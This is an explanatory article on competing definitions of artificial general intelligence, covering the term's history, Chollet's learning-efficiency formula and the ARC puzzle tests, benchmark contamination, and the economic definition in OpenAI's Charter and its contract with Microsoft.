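# Memorisation, generalisation and the dispute over what counts as artificial general intelligence

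## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with general ability at or above the human level. Researchers and companies disagree over what "general" and "human level" require, and two definitions dominate the argument. Under the economic definition, a system is an AGI when it can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Under the skill-acquisition definition, which builds on AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 account of intelligence, a system is an AGI only when it can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do. Skill drawn from stored patterns does not count towards that, however useful it is.

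A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A program with ready-made methods for nearly every kind of paid job could meet the economic definition and fail the other. If a program picked up new tasks as quickly as a bright ten-year-old but had not yet learned a job, it would meet only the second definition. More facts about a system do not always settle the dispute. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in one of the most advanced models of 2023, the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

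### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant a system that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve almost anywhere in industry or war where people would otherwise need a human mind. The jobs Gubrud gave as examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or have any competence its application did not require.

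AI researchers came to the term separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Voss (2002), a contributor to the book, was already using the abbreviation that August in *Essentials of general intelligence*, and described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything".

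The finished book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, emphasises learning throughout. In the preface, the editors ask for systems that can learn to solve problems they did not know about when their makers built them. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for a single speciality such as chess or medical diagnosis. They argue that AGI was the field's original goal and that most researchers dropped it because it proved so hard. They require, among other things, that a system get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them. They also concede that human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it serves the situations in which people evolved.

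For years only a small and rather unfashionable group championed AGI. Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* how business leaders then took up the term, and how it came to guide trillions of dollars of investment while its meaning shifted. OpenAI wrote the economic definition into its Charter in 2018. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare OpenAI's wording with that of two other companies. Google asks for AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while Microsoft acknowledges a common view of AGI as the point where AI can match people at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan observe that none of the three companies specifies which people it means: the best at each task, the average, or somebody picked at random.

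Lawyers need a firmer definition of AGI. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this in its collection of definitions. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold may reward delay or vagueness, even if the technology stays the same.

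*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as calling AGI "purely a marketing term". That is hard to reconcile with the more than ten years in which researchers used the term when they had little to sell. The opposite complaint, that business corrupted a purely scientific idea, does not fit the record well either, because Gubrud was already thinking of AGI as a replacement for workers.

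### Minsky's machines and McCarthy's

The disagreement is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces it to two conceptions of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Chollet contrasts this with a formulation linked to another founder, John McCarthy, in which machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

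A program that calculates income tax shows the difference. An accountant needs intelligence to do the calculation, so a program that gets it right meets Minsky's standard, however it works. To meet the other standard, the program would have to handle a new tax that nobody wrote into it.

The second formula, however, is a paraphrase of McCarthy's work by José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in AI testing. In slides for a summer school, Hernández-Orallo (2014) also quoted a definition that McCarthy did write, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which includes no condition about preparation. Chollet himself says that McCarthy expected generality to come from better stores of knowledge. The contrast is still useful, but it simplifies the two men's views.

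For some decades most researchers followed Minsky's approach, writing human skills into formal rules and human knowledge into databases. Until the mid-1980s many AI textbooks did not mention learning, which their writers dismissed as pure memorisation, according to Chollet. Friedberg, one of the earlier dissenters, argued in 1958 that anyone who wants a machine to practise a profession must either reduce the profession to exact instructions or build a machine that can manage without them.

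Today's leading systems don't fit neatly on either side. They learn their skills from examples, as the dissenters hoped, but their developers prepare them for as many tasks as possible and usually judge them task by task. Chollet has since linked the old contrast to the new one in a talk that getAbstract summarises. He put automating economically valuable tasks on the task-centred side and handling problems without prior preparation on the other.

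### How a language model learns, and how people test it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It learns by predicting text. For example, the training software might take the recipe line "Bring a large pan of salted water to the boil" and feed the model the words as far as "to the". The model then assigns a probability to every word that might follow. If it gives "boil", the actual next word, 20 per cent, the software adjusts the parameters to make that probability slightly higher next time. The software repeats this step over the training data, an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers usually then train the model further on sample answers and graded attempts, so that it follows instructions and reasons through problems.

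What the model gains from training is also disputed. To predict "boil", it may only need to store the phrase. But another recipe may give the amount of water for one person and then for four, and across thousands of such recipes a model will predict the second figure better if it has something like multiplication. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that predicting the next word demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Chollet, in the chapter *Future of AI* of *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a trained model as a curve fitted to data and so as a kind of database, whose contents stay fixed because the parameters stop changing when training ends. These descriptions are closer than they sound, since a database could hold methods as well as phrases. A model with fixed parameters can also work on new material that a user supplies, without changing those parameters.

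Researchers measure what a model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. They have the same weakness as a school exam, where a pupil who has seen the paper beforehand can get full marks and understand very little. Hernández-Orallo warned in 2014 that developers usually know a benchmark's problems in advance, and sometimes the solutions, and build what they learn from those problems into their systems. He concluded that such tests "evaluate the researchers, not their systems".

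With LLMs the same thing can happen unintentionally. Somebody posts a benchmark question and its answer on a web page, a developer collects that page with many others, and the model trains on it. The presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination. The model's answers are still correct, but the score no longer shows how well it would do on questions outside that data.

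As one remedy, Hernández-Orallo recommended generating fresh questions from a very large or infinite supply. This prevents a system from relying on stored answers, but does much less to prevent it from relying on stored methods, because a single method can solve endless questions of the same kind.

### Four ways to reach 5,050

The whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, and a person or a machine can find that sum in at least four ways.

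The first way to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to recite the answer. The sum is famous and many books print the answer beside it, so a solver that has stored both needs no arithmetic. The second way is to fill in a stored template. The solver puts 100 in place of n in the formula n(n + 1)/2 and works out 100 × 101 ÷ 2.

The third way is to combine known methods. Suppose the solver lacks the formula but knows that the average of an evenly spaced list is midway between its two ends, and that a total equals the average multiplied by the number of items. Nobody has shown it that these facts can be used together on this problem, but it combines them and gets 50.5 × 100. The fourth way is to devise a new method. A solver that knows little more than addition and multiplication studies the list until it notices that 1 and 100 make 101, 2 and 99 also make 101, and there are fifty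 such pairs.

All four solvers would get full marks on a benchmark with only this question. Variations on the question begin to show how they differ. If the list runs to 250, the stored answer is useless, while the formula gives 31,375. If the list runs to 100 but leaves out the multiples of 3, the formula alone gives the wrong total. The solver has to combine steps by finding the sum of the multiples of 3, which is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) = 1,683, and subtracting it from 5,050 to get 3,367.

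Showing that a solver can devise a method is harder, because novelty depends on the solver's past as much as on the task. The pairing trick is a discovery for a child who works it out, but the training data of any large model almost certainly contain it many times, so a model's use of the trick is no evidence that it can devise methods.

People use "memorisation" to mean reciting an answer or filling in a template, and some also use it for combining known methods. These different meanings cause much of the confusion in the dispute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, Chollet likened pure memorisation to reciting what one has seen before, which suggests stored answers. In 2026 he told Fast Company that current models struggle with unfamiliar games because they rely on "memorization and retrieval". By then such models could write working programs to order, which they couldn't do with stored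 answers alone, so the charge is plausible only if it also covers stored methods. A defender who takes "it only memorises" to mean "it only recites" can refute it with any new sum the model solves, but this won't persuade a critic who meant that the model fills in templates.

"Generalisation" causes similar trouble. It means performing well on cases that differ from those in training, and it comes in degrees. A solver that applies the formula to 250 for the first time has both generalised to a new number and reused a memorised method.

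Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked Chollet why the distinction should matter. If the training data cover everything that people do, a model can do all of it, so why must it also cope with what lies outside the data? Chollet replied that no training can cover everything a system might meet, because the world keeps changing. Yet in his 2019 paper he had allowed that a score on a task is the right measure of success when that task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. That may be true for a firm that wants its invoices read, but probably not for one that wants a machine to run an office through a crisis. This leaves open whether it matters how a system solves tasks, provided it solves them, and if so, for which purposes.

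## Chollet's 2019 definition and the first ARC test

Chollet's definition starts from a complaint about how researchers score AI. They usually measure skill at a task, such as chess or a video game, but a developer can raise that score without making the system any better at learning. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by writing human knowledge into the program, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by adding more training data.

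Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that records game situations, each with a good move attached. In a new situation, the program copies the move from the most similar one on record. With unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game, but those records would not help it play the next one. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were fairly similar. OpenAI Five learned the battle game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, however, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

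A machine's skill misleads people because, in humans, skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could probably have learned much else. With a program, the engineers may have done the learning. Some researchers complain of an "AI effect", in which critics stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet answers that the intelligence lay in the process that produced the chess program, not in the program itself. This answer fits Deep Blue better than it fits a network that learned from data, because the network did some of the learning itself. It then matters how much the machine needed in order to learn, which Chollet's formula is meant to measure.

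### How far generalisation reaches

Chollet grades generalisation in four steps. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because it never faces a position it hasn't accounted for. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind, such as sorting new photographs into cats and dogs after learning from thousands of labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. His example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he credited only people and possibly some other animals with it, placed machine learning at the local step, and doubted that even the most advanced systems had reached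 the broad one.

Novelty also depends on what the developers have seen. If they study a test and build what they learn into a program, as Hernández-Orallo warned, the questions are new to the program but not to them. Chollet therefore calls for "developer-aware generalisation", in which the task is new to both the system and the people who built it. Testing this requires questions that the developers have never seen.

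### The task, the system and the skill program

The formal part of the paper distinguishes between a task, an intelligent system and a skill program. The task presents situations, scores each response and returns feedback. The intelligent system takes in the situations and feedback and produces a skill program, a fixed procedure for doing that one task. For a game-playing AI, the training algorithm would be the intelligent system and the finished network would be the skill program.

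In the training phase, the system writes a skill program, observes how it performs in one situation, updates itself and writes another. In the evaluation phase, the last program is tested on new situations, and the system takes no part. Chollet defines skill as that program's average score over all possible runs of the evaluation. He therefore attributes high skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. He warns against comparing the evaluation to a school exam, because a child keeps learning during an exam. In his scheme, the exam would count as further training with the feedback left blank.

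### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet uses algorithmic complexity to compare what a system learns in training with what it needs for evaluation. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed type of computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The shortest program that prints a long record of coin flips is almost always about as long as the record. Programs are strings, so they have a complexity too. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a given b as input.

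Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of the task is then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

and lies between 0 and 1. Take again the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose that training consists of this one question, while evaluation asks for the sum up to many other numbers. The shortest program that is perfect in training just prints 5,050. That is almost no help in writing the formula n(n + 1)/2, so the difficulty is close to 1. Now let the training include the sums up to 250, 1,000 and several hundred other numbers. A list of all those answers would be longer than the formula, so the shortest perfect program is the formula itself. Nothing remains to work out, and the difficulty falls to about 0.

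Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. If Sol is 100 bits long and someone who already has TrainSol needs 30 more bits to produce it, the ratio is 0.3, while the explained share is 0.7. He also says that a task has zero difficulty when the shortest perfect training program is already good enough in evaluation, which agrees with the formula rather than his description.

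Chollet also argues that the simplest rule that fits the past may prepare a system badly for the future. In his example, a program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both but misclassifies the next point, −0.1 (true). A longer program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not how often, and Chollet chose the third point himself.

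### The full formula

The final version of GD also takes the system's starting state into account. The top of the fraction becomes H(Sol | TrainSol, IS), where IS is the system before training, so anything the developer built in no longer counts as difficult. Two further quantities measure what the system had to work with. Priors are the share of the solution that the starting system already supplies:

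P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS)] / H(Sol)

(The prose slips here too, in the opposite direction: one sentence describes the part that the starting system does not supply.) Experience is the relevant new information in the training data, added up step by step:

E = Σ [H(Sol | system so far) − H(Sol | system so far, new data)] / H(Sol)

P and E count only information that bears on the task. If a system already knows a million recipes when it learns chess, they add almost nothing to P. P can never be more than 1, because a system cannot start with more than the whole solution. E has no upper limit, because a useful fact counts each time the system sees it until the system absorbs it. The same fact might count ten times for a slow learner and once for a fast one.

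Chollet then defines the intelligence of a system as

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)]

The central term is the fraction at the end, which divides the task's difficulty by the system's prior knowledge and experience. The sum Σ runs over each training curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill, and p is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time therefore loses about half its score. The symbol θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the formula's user places on solving it. The average covers all the tasks in a chosen scope. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill that the system can reach.

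Under Chollet's definition, as Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, if two agents learn a task equally well, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage. For example, let one unit be the information in a whole solution, and let ω, θ and the sum of the probabilities each equal 1. Systems A and B reach the same skill on the same task, and both have a GD of 0.5 and a P of 0.2. A needs 9.8 units of experience, for a total of 10, and B needs 999.8, for a total of 1,000. A then scores 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 and B scores 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005, so A counts as a hundred times as intelligent as B.

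The example holds GD equal because priors lower a system's score in two ways. They increase the denominator, and they reduce GD in the numerator because the system has less of the solution left to find. A program that starts with the complete solution has a GD of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

The weight ω brings the formula closer to the economic definition than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Chollet calls the choice of values subjective and says only that a measure of human-like intelligence should put high value on tasks that matter to people. A user could set ω to the yearly wage bill for each kind of work and θ to the standard of a competent employee. The scores of A and B would still be a hundredfold apart, because a higher wage raises both by the same factor. Without the fraction, the two systems would tie, and the formula would measure skill weighted by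 its economic value, which is roughly what the economic definition measures. In this example, the whole difference between the definitions comes from dividing by priors and experience. In its statement *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's tests, calls the economic definition "a useful goal" but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

The formula leaves out computing power, time and energy, though Chollet mentions that one could add them. The omission matters when people cite costs in support of his view. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as confirming his framework. But the finding comes from an analysis of cost, and a system that is cheap to run can still have needed an enormous amount of data.

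### Lengths that nobody can compute

No one has worked out a real system's score, because algorithmic complexity is not computable. A program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter program. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of the true value.

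Gurevich's second objection would hold even if someone could do the calculation, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Chollet notes, correctly, that changing the language alters complexities by no more than a constant, but GD is a ratio, and a large constant can change it greatly. Suppose that in one language the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100. In a second language that adds a million to every length, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from trivial to almost as hard as possible. Gurevich invented this second language to make the point, and he accepts that people could in principle agree on a language with as little built-in information as possible. He also doesn't think Chollet's idea depends on the mathematics. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is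 at least one manifestation of intelligence.

An earlier definition had run into the same trouble. Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent, π, in an environment, μ, that responds to its actions with rewards. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which rewards have this limit. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has about a millionth. Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in a single environment of small weight and fails almost everywhere else.

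Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings and do not lower its score for what its designers built in. A slow learner loses rewards it could have collected early on, but an agent whose designers had supplied the right behaviour for every simple environment would lose none and would count as highly intelligent. In this respect their definition is closer to the economic one, although theirs covers all computable environments and the economic one covers only paid work.

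Few later readers have defended the weights in *Universal Intelligence*. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) criticise what was Hutter's own definition, concluding that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference computer. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

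### Measuring against people

Chollet objects to a universal scale for a different reason. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that the tasks people care about are the only scope anyone can currently assess. Human intelligence, in his view, is general only in the way that a fit human body is. An athlete can run, swim and climb, which is far more than evolution on the savannah required, but could not survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow.

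A measure of learning efficiency does not have to be human-centred. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) mentions a proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues, also from 2026, to measure how systems acquire skills without taking human cognition as the reference point. The choice of reference point affects what "general" means. Chollet sees general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. Systems differ in the range of tasks they can learn and in how efficiently they learn them, so deciding whether AGI has arrived requires a threshold. ARC Prize sets it at the learning efficiency of humans, without specifying which humans or at what age.

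Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, observes that children learn better than adults in many studies, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula weakens this objection because small children cannot learn many tasks to the required standard at all. On tasks that both can learn, however, an adult who learns more slowly does score lower, and the adult's existing knowledge lowers the score further. Chen also imagines two students, one who starts fast but slows down after learning 90 per cent of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chollet would fix the required skill level before comparing them, which gives a definite answer, but that answer may change with the level chosen.

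Others doubt that intelligence requires learning. Under the definition proposed in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), an LLM with fixed parameters that consistently gives right answers in some field is intelligent in that field, even if it can learn nothing more. Efficiency in acquiring skill is a separate dimension. In Chollet's scheme the same frozen model would be a skill program, so the disagreement is mostly over whether "intelligence" should mean the skill or the efficiency of acquiring it. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet had claimed less than such critics suppose, writing that many definitions may be valid and that his was not the "one true" definition. He offered it as a guide for research and a basis for new tests.

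### Coloured grids

Such a test cannot use the formula. Chollet considered it impractical to measure a system's prior knowledge in full, and advised researchers to compare only systems that start with similar priors. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, is meant to allow such comparisons by basing every puzzle on knowledge that all people have.

The puzzles use rectangular grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with each cell in one of ten colours. A test-taker sees about three pairs of grids on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer and the colour of every cell. An answer is correct only if every cell is right. The original design allowed three attempts, which the organisers later reduced to two.

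In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) describes one of the puzzles. Three pink rectangles, some of them with holes, lie on a light blue background. In the answer, each rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and yellow fills the holes. Most people can see the rule from two worked examples. A program that has never seen the puzzle must recognise that the pink cells form objects, that an object has an outside and an inside, and that the two get different colours.

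Concepts like these come from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others developed to describe what infants assume about the world. Chollet took four groups of assumptions from it: objects hold together, persist when hidden and affect one another by contact; some objects are agents that pursue goals; small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted; and space has distances, directions, insides and outsides. ARC puzzles need no language or facts about the world, so in principle neither an English speaker nor a machine trained on a lot of text has an advantage.

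Psychologists have not settled what belongs on the list. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a program for solving ARC puzzles, Spelke and her colleague Katherine Kinzler described four main systems in 2007 and considered a fifth, for social understanding, and later work extended the theory to six. Chollet listed the uncertainty about core knowledge among ARC's weaknesses.

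The 2019 paper describes 1,000 puzzles, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation. Chollet published 400 of the evaluation puzzles and kept the other 200 hidden so that developers could not prepare for them. The organisers later described the hidden puzzles as two sets of 100. They use one set to test commercial models over the internet, where some puzzles could leak, and reserve the other for programs that run offline.

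### The scores before 2024

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the winner solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles and that no entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, passed 1 per cent. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 0 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles when testers asked it directly for the answers. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

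The winning program, by a competitor called icecuber, worked by brute force. It tried enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, to find ones that turned every example input into the matching output. Its author had to think of the operations beforehand, so much of its success came from priors. By 2023, the best score on the private puzzles had risen only to 33 per cent.

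Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled from 2020 to early 2024, while language models grew larger and memorised more. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that scaling up language models did little for this kind of puzzle. The broader claim depends on already accepting the skill-acquisition definition, because the same models were becoming steadily more useful, which counts as progress under the economic definition.

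The test was also a weaker measure than its makers had hoped. When they pooled all the entries from 2020, they found that the teams had together solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles, all using some form of brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that much of the set gave no useful signal about AGI. Contestants had also received around 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles over the years, and each score could reveal a little about the hidden answers. In a later New York University study, paid online workers solved 99 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles, but that figure counts a puzzle as solved if any one of ten workers solved it.

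ARC-AGI-1 scores a system by the share of puzzles it solves, so it tests skill under special conditions and does not measure efficiency directly. It limits the examples for each puzzle but does not adjust the score for what a system learned earlier. Chollet had wanted puzzles for which nobody could easily produce more data, but Moffitt has since written a generator that makes unlimited new examples of all 400 training puzzles. These examples do not reveal the rule of any hidden puzzle, but they let a developer's system practise extensively with the format. In 2019 Chollet had also sketched a better design, in which the test-taker could keep asking for new examples and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which measures action efficiency, later moved in that direction.

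Chollet conjectured that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and said it might prove entirely wrong. He had not tested whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

### Pretraining as priors or as experience

GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of text when it attempted the puzzles. In Chollet's formula, that text could count as either experience or priors, and he does not specify in the 2019 paper which is right for a language model. For simplicity, he assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors. The text counts as experience if the system being measured is the training algorithm with an untrained network, but as part of the priors if it is the trained model at the moment a user shows it a puzzle. ARC Prize now defines prior knowledge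 as what an entity knows about a task's domain before meeting the task, which suggests that the text belongs to the priors.

Whether pretraining counts as experience or as priors can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model took in 1,000 units of relevant information during pretraining, much of it repeated, and ended up with 99 per cent of the solution to some task. If pretraining counts as experience, and GD is 0.5 for the untrained network, the score is 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.0005. If it counts as priors, the 1,000 units are replaced by 0.99, because priors include only the information the system has at the start, not everything it took in to get there. GD can then be at most 0.01, since only a hundredth of the solution remains to be found. If that hundredth comes from one well-chosen example, priors and experience add up to 1, and the score can be as high as 0.01, twenty times the first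 score.

Researchers disagree about how to distinguish priors from learning. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) treats pretraining as learning, because it supplies information that gives a model a head start, and contrasts it with giving a network a prior from which it can then learn new tasks. The paper also concedes that pretraining influences what a network learns easily, which is part of what a prior does.

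The same problem arises with people. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that an adult who picks up a new video game in minutes has already spent many hours playing others, and that some advocates of deep learning regard human evolution as a vast pretraining phase. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares DNA to a large pretrained model. If evolution counts as experience, the human advantage in efficiency may be much smaller than it looks.

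Chollet answers that evolution passes on very little. Natural selection transmits information slowly and can record only stable features of the world that affect survival, and people share most of their core knowledge with other primates. That is a fair reason to think that the human inheritance is small compared with an LLM's training data, but it does not settle which term of the formula either belongs in. His later account of core knowledge makes this harder to decide. In 2019 he described it as innate, but he and his colleagues later wrote that children acquire it, typically before the age of four. By that age a child has had several years of practice with objects, and some of that practice counts as experience under the formula.

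## The economic definition and tests on paid work

Under the economic definition, only a model's finished work counts, so it does not matter whether its training is classed as priors or as experience. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, turned this idea into an "employment test". He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, quotes him as saying that to pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

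The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the employment test as harder than earning a university degree alongside human students, and the degree as probably harder than making coffee in a stranger's house.

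Nilsson argued in 2005 that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed to test for this by counting the jobs machines could do, and he expected them to pass by learning. He urged researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than a separate program for every job.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a threshold, whereas Nilsson had proposed a scale. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Holding OpenAI to this promise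 requires knowing what counts as AGI, and the wording of the definition leaves several choices open.

### The Charter's wording

"Most" in the economic definition could mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. In a clinic with nine clerks who earn $30,000 each and one surgeon who earns $300,000, a system that could replace all the clerks would do 90 per cent of the jobs but only 47 per cent of the work by pay. It would therefore meet the definition if "most" means jobs, but not if it means pay.

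Whether a system meets the definition also depends on which year's work is the standard. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of that work. Farm machinery would therefore come close to meeting a standard based on the work of 1800, and a tractor with a driver would be excluded only because the definition requires the system to be "autonomous".

OpenAI's definition does not mention physical work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases it as covering "cognitive tasks", which would exclude Nilsson's cleaner and roofer's helper. The Charter also does not mention cost. Suppose a system designs a better logo than a freelancer who charges $200, but uses $5,000 worth of computing power. It would outperform the freelancer but be too expensive to replace them.

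"Outperform" is stricter than the usual paraphrase, in which an AGI works at least as well as people. As Fletcher and Khan complained, OpenAI does not specify which people an AGI must outperform. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand programs that each do one occupation might qualify together. OpenAI and Microsoft used the singular when they copied the definition into a contract a year later.

### AGI as a contract term

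Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI needed money for computing power and agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" in return. The licence excluded anything that counted as AGI. VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

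In a 36-page contract, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public years later as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A thousand programs that each did one job would be hard to count as a single system of this kind. Fortune noted that only OpenAI could declare that it had built AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it would do so too early.

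The $100 billion threshold from 2023 made the condition more concrete. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as supplementing the Charter's wording. The sum was roughly the total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, and was not a measure of intelligence. The documents that Willison quotes require only "the ability to generate" this profit, so OpenAI could in principle have met the condition while losing money. Somebody would have had to estimate what its systems could earn.

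Profit is a poor measure of capability. If ten companies had equally good systems that could do every job, competition might leave none of them with much profit. A narrow product with no rivals, such as a program that only places advertisements, might earn $100 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, which took the final decision away from OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI earlier. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that nobody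 had explained how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

Both chief executives seemed to doubt the term's value. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim the milestone for itself, as The Decoder recalled when the new contract came out.

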